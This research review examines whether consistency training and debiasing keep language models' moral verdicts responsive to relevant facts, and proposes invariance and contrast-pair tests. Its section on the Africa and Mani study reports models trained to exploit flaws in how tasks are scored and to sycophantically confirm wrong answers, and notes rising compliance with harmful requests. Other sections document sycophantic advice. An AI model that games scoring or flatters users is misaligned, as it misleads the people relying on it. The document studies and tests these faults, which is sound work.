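Image recognition researchers found a similar problem while trying to stop adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to affect what a person sees but large enough to fool a classifier. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) pointed out that classifiers also make the opposite error, keeping the same answer when a change alters what the image shows. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more prone to this error than ordinary ones.

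*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into what people read as a "5", but overly robust classifiers still labeled it a "3".

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test images, it would keep giving the correct original label as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They stayed within that limit but tried to change which digit people would see. The classifier agreed with people only 60% of the time on images altered by their program, and 12% of the time on images altered by hand, which is about as often as a random guess would.

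This classifier was trained with the correct label of each original image, much as consistency training uses the model's answer to each clean prompt. The labels kept it from collapsing into one answer for every digit, but it still ignored meaningful changes close to each training image. So protection against collapse doesn't prevent over-invariance when the set of "irrelevant" changes is too broad.

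Defining an irrelevant change by its size was a mistake, and it would work even worse for moral dilemmas. Changing "$200" to "$20,000" adds only a few characters, while retelling the whole story in other words may change nothing that matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva limited their trivial edits to about 10% of the text, but they also had to tell the model making the edits not to change relationships, intentions or outcomes, which requires moral judgment.

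Tramèr and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose we had a measure of similarity that always placed an image closer to others with the same correct label than to any with a different one. We could then label any new image by finding the most similar labeled example, so building the measure is as hard as solving the original task. Likewise, a rule that perfectly separated relevant from irrelevant edits would come close to solving moral judgment. But developers don't need a perfect rule, because they can train only on changes they are confident about, such as the order of the options.

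The image experiments by Tramèr and colleagues show that over-invariance can happen under this kind of training, but not how common it would be in a language model. The experiments used simple digits because classifiers can't yet resist large changes to more complex images, and the attacks searched deliberately for failures.

### More consistent, but no better

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the clearest evidence that moral verdicts can become more consistent without becoming better. Their training rewarded good arguments rather than consistency, but consistency still rose.

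The study used 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that each dilemma, as encoded, involved two duties that a person could fulfill separately but not together. Pairing every dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, produced 780 prompts.

Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, wrote eight arguments for each prompt and then judged them itself. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. To turn the results into a strength $s_i$ for each argument, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues assumed that argument $i$ beats argument $j$ with probability

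$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}},$$

where $\nu > 1$ leaves room for ties. If $\nu$ is 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. After a penalty for length, training made arguments more likely if they scored above the average of the other seven.

The model judged arguments reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, when the model picked the same argument in both orders, its choice matched the human preference 78.5% of the time.

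The table shows results for the model before and after training, and for the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt. The targeted examples demonstrated the desired behavior, while the random ones did not.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four targeted examples | Four random examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict flips with option order, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
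| Verdict flips with option order, clear cases | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

The flips come from MoralChoice dilemmas. Training more than halved the flip rate in the ambiguous ones, but either verdict may be defensible there, so we shouldn't expect much better judgment from the lower rate alone. Some of the drop may also come from reduced noise, since the models answered at a temperature of 0.7.

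The next three rows come from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social sycophancy that uses advice posts. To measure siding with the narrator, it presents a conflict from both people's points of view and counts how often a model tells both that they weren't in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains that favoring both users requires inconsistent moral judgments. A model that always cleared the narrator would fail every pair, but one that always blamed the narrator would get a perfect score, so the test detects only one kind of constant verdict. Clearing both people can also be reasonable if nobody was at fault.

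Accepting the user's framing means adopting a doubtful assumption in the question. *ELEPHANT* gives the example of someone who was almost hit by a car and asks how to become more fearless. A reply that only offers tips accepts the framing, while a better one might say that the fear is reasonable. The increase in this behavior after training, from 5.2% to 7.5%, is probably real, because scoring with a larger judge model also showed an increase, from 54.3% to 58.6%. The true rate is unclear because the two judges' figures are so far apart.

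In the fables test, the model chooses the moral of a story from five options. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 points after consistency training (uncertainty range 1.5 to 4.8). Greater consistency probably didn't cause this loss. In another run, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues applied the training to the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. That run was about as consistent across option orders but recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points.

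Training mostly changed how the model argued. The model wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and it gave more direct verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will rely on whatever premise the user supplies, which fits the finding that the model accepted the user's framing more often after training.

The four targeted examples seem to give the same consistency with less effort, but the set used for MoralChoice differed from the one used for *ELEPHANT*. The fall in flips to 2.1% and the rise in accepted framing to 29.0% therefore come from different prompts. On MoralChoice, the targeted examples also led the model to call 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, compared with 5 without them and 103 with random examples. This looks like a mild loss of case detail, because the model treated some easy cases as hard.

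The trained model still distinguished clear cases from ambiguous ones. It labeled only 3 of the clear cases irresolvable, and it recognized ambiguity in 19.1% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.0%. No test checked whether the verdict changed when the stakes were raised or a relationship was altered, so we don't know from this study whether the model became less sensitive to those features. The study does show that a drop in order flips is poor evidence of better judgment, though it covers only one small model, with one run of each training version.

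### Consistency can strengthen a bad habit

Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether consistency training reduces or worsens bad behavior. They trained seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods and measured the fault again.

Two of the seven methods were output-level and activation-level training. The other five had the model generate its own training answers and usually checked them for quality or agreement. One kept an answer only if it matched the one the model gave when reasoning step by step or using a structured format. Another had the model revise its own draft.

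| Fault | Share of runs that reduced it, all methods | Average change, output-level | Average change, activation-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad bad behavior learned from narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on coincidental patterns | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

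The sycophantic models had learned from about 20 conversations in which a user correctly answered an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed the answer. They also confirmed wrong answers, and consistency training usually made them do so more often.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens behavior that stays stable across prompts and weakens behavior that varies. As evidence, they found that the sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the attempts to exploit scoring varied much more. Their explanation is plausible, but training models on their own ordinary answers, with no consistency step, also reduced the first two faults in most runs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from retraining in general. This control training did not increase sycophancy, so something about the consistency methods probably did.

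These results seem to conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound, whereas their own models were already sycophantic and learned from sycophantic targets. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean prompt in their example asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, without giving a user's answer the model could agree with. Perhaps the narrow training had made the models confirm things even when there was nothing to confirm.

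The danger for ordinary chatbots is probably smaller than the table suggests. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained-only versions of Llama 3.1, but had almost no effect on the chatbot versions. Still, compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113, which is a good reason to repeat safety tests after this kind of training.

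If Africa and Mani are right about stable behavior, consistency training would help least with a moral habit that appears in every version of a prompt. For example, a model that reassures everyone or sides with every narrator is already consistent.

### Do models already give stock answers?

Several studies find that models' advice and moral reasoning vary less between cases than people's do. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The posts came from 14 contexts, including r/AmItheAsshole posts where readers had blamed the narrator and posts where they hadn't. A judge model sorted the replies into five approaches, such as supportive, challenging and purely practical. Depending on the model, 91.3% to 99.8% of replies were supportive,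 compared with 46.2% of human replies. When other models judged the replies, the size of the gap changed, but the human replies were still supportive less often.

This uniformity seems to come largely from chatbot training. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, supportive replies rose from 26.9% after pretraining to 74.0% in the finished chatbot.

Word choice shows a similar pattern. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four small or inexpensive models with the top community reply to each of 11,565 posts. People used therapy language such as "boundaries" and "healing" much more on some topics than on others, while the models used it often on every topic. The models also hedged no matter how clear the situation was.

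In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic moral dilemmas to 13 models and used a judge model to sort the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

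Kasat and colleagues describe the answers as "logically indistinguishable", which goes too far. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a verdict, not the verdict itself. Two answers could both appeal to human dignity and be at stage 6, even if one justifies stealing food and the other condemns it. Scores this close to the top of the scale also leave little room for variation.

The other two studies measure tone, which can stay the same while the advice changes. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that six models follow a well-defined template when they express empathy, but it cautions against concluding that the replies are the same in every context. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that listed the same generic features for every case would look perfectly stable in a test like Kilov and colleagues'. An unchanged verdict isn't always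 a failure, since Sauter and Schirmer found that people's verdicts also stay the same when an added detail is redundant, such as emotional language in a crisis where lives are already at stake.

Making models more varied doesn't solve the problem alone. Kumar and colleagues trained OLMo to imitate human replies, which restored the variety, but its challenges were often cynical and its support often encouraged bad decisions. Experienced advice-givers ranked these replies above the original chatbot's only about a quarter of the time. The researchers got better results when they used human replies to choose the approach, let the model write the advice, and then trained it for quality. Raters expected this version to help more in the long term than the original, but also saw more potential for harm.

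Kumar and colleagues also found that the model's internal activations were a better predictor than its replies of which approach suited a situation. So a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer may still represent the differences between cases, and further training could teach it to use them.

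## How can one test that debiasing has kept the responses worth keeping?

Testers can give a model the same invariance pairs and contrast pairs before and after debiasing. If the debiasing works, the model's verdicts will change much less often on the invariance pairs, but it will respond to the contrast pairs about as strongly as before. Researchers have tested language software with both kinds of pair since 2020, but nobody appears to have published such a before-and-after test for moral verdicts.

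### Tests borrowed from software engineering

Programmers often don't know what output a program should give, but they do know how the output should change when the input changes. For example, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results. They call checks like this metamorphic tests.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for language software as a method named CheckList. Its invariance tests use edits that should leave the answer unchanged, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet addressed to an airline. In directional tests, the edit should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make a program rate it as more positive, so the program fails if its rating rises by more than 0.1. Neither kind of test requires anyone to decide the correct rating for the original tweet.

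Google's commercial program for rating sentiment failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on the standard benchmark. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not affect the answer, but it did in 11.8% of cases for BERT and 9.4% for RoBERTa. Replacing the name in only one question gives the two questions different meanings, yet BERT treated them as equivalent in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Testing only for invariance, by replacing the name in both questions, would have missed this larger problem.

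*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) focuses on small edits that change the correct answer. In one example, a model has to say whether a sentence about two similar dogs is true of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%.

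A model passes one of these contrast sets only if it gets every version right. This is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each version right would pass only 66% of sets of four. A moral test could apply the same rule by making both an irrelevant and a relevant edit to each case, and giving credit only if the model responds correctly to both. Otherwise a model could get credit for ignoring wording in some stories and responding to the facts in others, without ever doing both in the same story.

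Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. The same is true of any test of debiasing.

### What researchers want from moral tests

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a program for testing models' moral judgment. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations.

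The roadmap calls for testers to vary a range of relevant and irrelevant details in each case, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed one of the roadmap's authors. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Varying such details produces both contrast pairs, where a relevant detail changes, and invariance pairs, where only irrelevant ones do. The roadmap also recommends repeating each case in other wordings and formats, and writing new cases, because models have already been trained on the published ones and the commentary on them.

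Testing on new cases is particularly important after debiasing, because a model trained to ignore the order of options in one set of stories may have learned something specific to those stories. Testers should therefore keep some stories, and some kinds of edit, out of the training data.

Haas and colleagues also worry about what they call the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* summarizes it, a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tries to detect this by challenging individual steps in a model's argument, since an imitation should fail when questioned. Pairs can show whether a model's advice follows the relevant facts, which is most of what a user needs, but they can't show whether its reasoning is real.

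*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral abilities. Three-quarters compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 41% checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

They argue that reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so there are no agreed answers to grade against. Testers should instead look for what we expect from each other: verdicts within a reasonable range, adequate justifications, consistency across morally similar situations, and understandable mistakes. Their other objection is that in nearly all existing tests, the writer has already picked out everything that matters. Contrast pairs are especially prone to this, since an edited detail such as $20,000 stands out in a three-sentence story. Testers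 should put some of the edits in longer stories that include irrelevant details, as Kilov and colleagues did in *Discerning What Matters*.

### An illustrative score

Suppose a developer tries two debiasing methods on the same model and tests each version on 100 invariance pairs and 100 contrast pairs. The figures are invented, and the suggested score is based on the published methods, but researchers have not validated it for moral verdicts.

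| Version | Verdicts changed, invariance pairs | Verdicts changed, contrast pairs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Method A | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| Method B | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Method B makes the model the most consistent, but it also makes the model ignore most of the relevant facts that used to change its verdict. Subtracting the invariance figure from the contrast figure puts method A first and method B well below the original model. Medical researchers score diagnostic tests in a similar way, by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers at random scores about 0, because it changes its verdict on about half of each set.

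Developers shouldn't report only the difference. If a method lowered the invariance figure to 0 and the contrast figure to 40, the difference would be 40. That is better than the original score, but the model would have lost a third of its responses to relevant facts. Developers should publish both rates and decide in advance how large a loss on contrast pairs they would accept.

They would also need more than 100 pairs. Method A's improvement on invariance pairs, from 25 to 5, is too large to be chance. Its loss on contrast pairs, from 60 to 55, has a margin of error of about 14 points if we treat the two runs as independent, so the true loss could be zero or as high as 19 points. Detecting a 5-point loss clearly would take about 800 contrast pairs. Comparing each pair's result before and after debiasing can reduce that number, because many pairs will not change.

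### Noise, direction and size

Some of these changes would have happened without any edit to the prompt. Suppose that rerunning identical prompts changes 8% of the original model's verdicts, 4% of method A's and 1% of method B's, and that these noise floors are the same for both sets of pairs. Subtracting them leaves invariance figures of 17, 1 and 1, and contrast figures of 52, 51 and 9. Methods A and B therefore reduced the framing effect equally, and B looked more consistent only because its answers were less random.

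The difference score stays the same here because both figures drop by the same noise floor. It would change if the contrast pairs contained more close cases, which have a higher noise floor, so testers should measure the noise in both sets.

For contrast pairs, counting changes by direction removes the noise without a separate floor. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers "tell him" before the edit, and $q$ the probability afterwards. The rate of changes towards telling, minus the rate of changes away from it, is

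$$(1-p)q - p(1-q) = q - p,$$

which is exactly how far the edit moved the model. Suppose 52 of the original model's 60 changes went in the expected direction and 8 went the other way, while method A's 55 split 53 to 2. The net figures are 44 and 51, so method A has improved the model's response to relevant facts, even though the total number of changes fell.

This doesn't work as well for invariance pairs, because a wording could push the verdict one way in one story and the opposite way in another, and the effects would cancel out. The direction of a shift can still reveal overcorrection. For example, *SWAYed by False Premises* reports that an instruction not to be sycophantic made two Claude models more likely to disagree with the user.

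Counting changed verdicts also hides how strongly a model responded. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) points out that a manipulation flips a model's answer only when its push is larger than the margin by which the model originally favored that answer. On factual questions, training models to follow instructions made them more robust mainly by widening that margin.

The same thing could happen with moral verdicts. Suppose a model rates telling your friend's partner at 45 out of 100 and recommends it only above 50. A slanted wording adds 10 points and a larger loss adds 15, so either one flips the verdict. After training, the model rates telling at 30, and both edits still add the same number of points, but neither flips the verdict. Someone who counted flips would conclude that training had removed both the framing effect and the response to stakes, when it had only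 made the model favor silence more strongly.

Testers should therefore collect ratings or answer probabilities as well as verdicts, and report the average shift for each set of pairs. The ratio of the two shifts would be misleading. Suppose relevant edits move the original model by 30 points and irrelevant ones by 10, a ratio of 3. If method B reduces those shifts to 4 points and 1 point, the ratio rises to 4, although the model now barely responds to either kind of edit.

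A tester needs to report contested pairs separately, without scoring them as pass or fail. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 37.9% of their dilemmas were stable under trivial edits but flipped when the point of view changed. If a tester counted all of those point-of-view rewrites as irrelevant, that one debatable decision could dominate the score.

It also helps to check that the test can detect a bad model. Kilov and colleagues did this for MORPH-1K by running a much weaker model. Its lists of relevant features for different versions of the same case were sometimes no more similar than lists for unrelated cases. For a test of debiasing, a good control would be a model instructed to always recommend silence. It should pass every invariance pair but give the same recommendation for both cases in every contrast pair.

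### What should survive in the savings case

In the $200 version of the savings case, debiasing should stop the verdict from depending on the order of the options, but the model should still respond to these edits:

| Response to keep | Edit | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | The loss rises to $2,000, then to $20,000 | Support for telling him rises at each step |
| Relationships | You are the accountant the couple hired together | Support for telling him rises, because you have a duty to both of them |
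| Facts that alter obligations | Your friend says that you may tell him after all | Her request no longer counts against telling him |
| Facts that alter obligations | The partner has a history of violence | Support for telling him falls |
| Real uncertainty | The prompt doesn't give the size of the loss | The model asks about it, or gives a less definite answer |

Testing a loss of $2,000 as well as $20,000 helps catch a model that responds only to extreme amounts. Testers should also combine edits, such as making the partner violent and increasing the loss. If the model becomes more supportive of telling the partner as the loss grows, even when the partner is violent, it may have learned a crude rule about money.

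Changing the friend to a stranger is a contested edit, so no particular response is correct. But if the original model protected the friend's secret much more strongly than the stranger's, and the debiased model protects both equally, the debiasing method has made the model more impartial. The developer should know this even if some philosophers would approve of the change.

Debiasing can easily remove appropriate uncertainty, because more consistent answers look like an improvement. Suppose the $2,000 case is close, and the original model recommends telling the partner in 55% of runs. If debiasing raises the figure to 100%, users may now get confident advice on a case that could reasonably go either way. Random answers are a poor way to express doubt, though. Ideally, the model would weakly recommend telling the partner every time and describe keeping the secret as also defensible. Testers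 need to read the replies to check for this, because the verdicts alone won't show it.

### Who should label the pairs?

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write contrast sets by hand, and estimate that one person can write around 1,000 examples in about a week for many language tasks. Automating this is difficult because a program would usually have to be able to do the task already to reliably make edits that change the correct answer. They also advise against watching a model's answers while writing, since this tends to produce a test of that model's weaknesses. For debiasing, that means labeling the pairs before anyone sees the results.

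People's moral judgments are also unstable, so relying on one person's verdicts is risky. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favored the same one.

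A researcher could label a contrast pair by showing people both versions and asking whether the edit gives a reason to change the verdict, and in which direction. This would be better than collecting a verdict on each version and checking whether the two differ, because some of those differences would be noise. Using several labelers also helps. If each one independently made a mistake 20% of the time, a majority of five would be wrong only about 6% of the time. The benefit is smaller when labelers make the same mistakes, as people often do.

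Some changes of mind are improvements. Many of the steadier participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts over time, which could mean they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues note that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so labelers should also record their reasons.

Models could help by suggesting considerations that people miss. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that scoring guides written by models contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct moral considerations as guides written by people, but more considerations don't necessarily make a better guide. Kilov and colleagues point out that letting a model make the final decision is circular, because it assumes that the judge already has the ability the test is supposed to measure.

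### Do the labels bring in the labeler's ethics?

The labels on contrast pairs depend to some extent on moral views. Someone who believes in special duties to friends will label some pairs differently from an impartialist. But invariance pairs have the same problem. Lee and colleagues' test of omission bias, for example, depends on a contestable assumption about doing and allowing harm. Leaving out the contrast pairs would therefore not make a test neutral, and would only let testers avoid saying which responses were worth keeping.

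Contrast pairs also require less agreement than an answer key. A utilitarian and a Kantian could disagree about whether to tell the partner about a $20,000 loss, yet agree that the case for telling him is stronger than it was at $200. Testers could recruit labelers with different moral views, score only the pairs where nearly all of them agree on which way the judgment should shift, and report the rest as contested. This is compatible with Snoswell and colleagues' view that hard cases have no answer key, because it doesn't require a correct verdict for any case.

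The drawback is that the scored pairs will tend to be the easier ones. The labelers could also share a blind spot, especially if they all come from one culture. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need separate tests of moral competence for different cultures.

Existing datasets can supply candidates, but labelers would still have to sort them. Sauter and Schirmer, for example, chose kinds of context known to change people's judgments, but a context can do that without being a good reason to change them. The original model's responses aren't an ideal standard either. If it gave too much weight to vivid descriptions of suffering, a weaker response after debiasing could be an improvement. Comparing the model before and after debiasing shows that a response has changed, but we need the labels to judge whether the change is a problem.

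### Checking for a stable ranking

One can detect some failures without labels. If a model judges disloyalty worse than disobedience, and disobedience worse than unfairness, it should also judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking of the options can describe the model's choices.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care, which makes 21 pairs. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. A set passed the basic test if a single ranking of the principles matched the model's preference in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed, but only 8 did when the model also had to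 favor the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time.

Wasson and colleagues fairly describe most of the rankings as weak or unstable, but the models did far better than chance. If every preference were random, only about 1 set in 400 would form a consistent ranking, since $7!/2^{21} \approx 0.0024$.

The effect of order is more worrying. Reversing the two options changed the model's ranking, or the way it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it counts even a swap between two nearly tied principles. But some changes were drastic. At one level of severity, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other.

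Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across severity levels and orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. None of these averaged rankings matched any of the individual sets.

For example, suppose that under one wording, a model judges X worse than Y 90% of the time, Y worse than Z 90% of the time, and Z worse than X 60% of the time. Under another wording, it judges Y worse than X 60% of the time, Z worse than Y 60% of the time, and X worse than Z 90% of the time. Both sets of choices are circular. But on average the model judges X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and X worse than Z, each 65% of the time, which looks like a modest but orderly preference. Developers who debias a model by averaging over several forms of a question should therefore test the individual forms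 too.

Comparing transitivity before and after debiasing could reveal damage that checking each pair separately would miss. The models in this study answered without reasoning first, so models that reason first may do better. A single ranking may be the wrong goal for a model that serves people with different values. Wasson and colleagues therefore tested whether each set of choices could come from a mixture of rankings, and 13 of the 60 sets could.

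As they acknowledge, transitivity is necessary for weighing moral values against each other but doesn't prove that a model is doing so. A model that ranked violations by the length of the sentences describing them would pass a transitivity test. So would a model that always chose the first option, provided the principles always appeared in the same sequence, because its ranking would match that sequence. Reversing the options would expose that model by reversing its ranking, but only contrast pairs would show whether a model with a stable ranking responds to the facts of a case.
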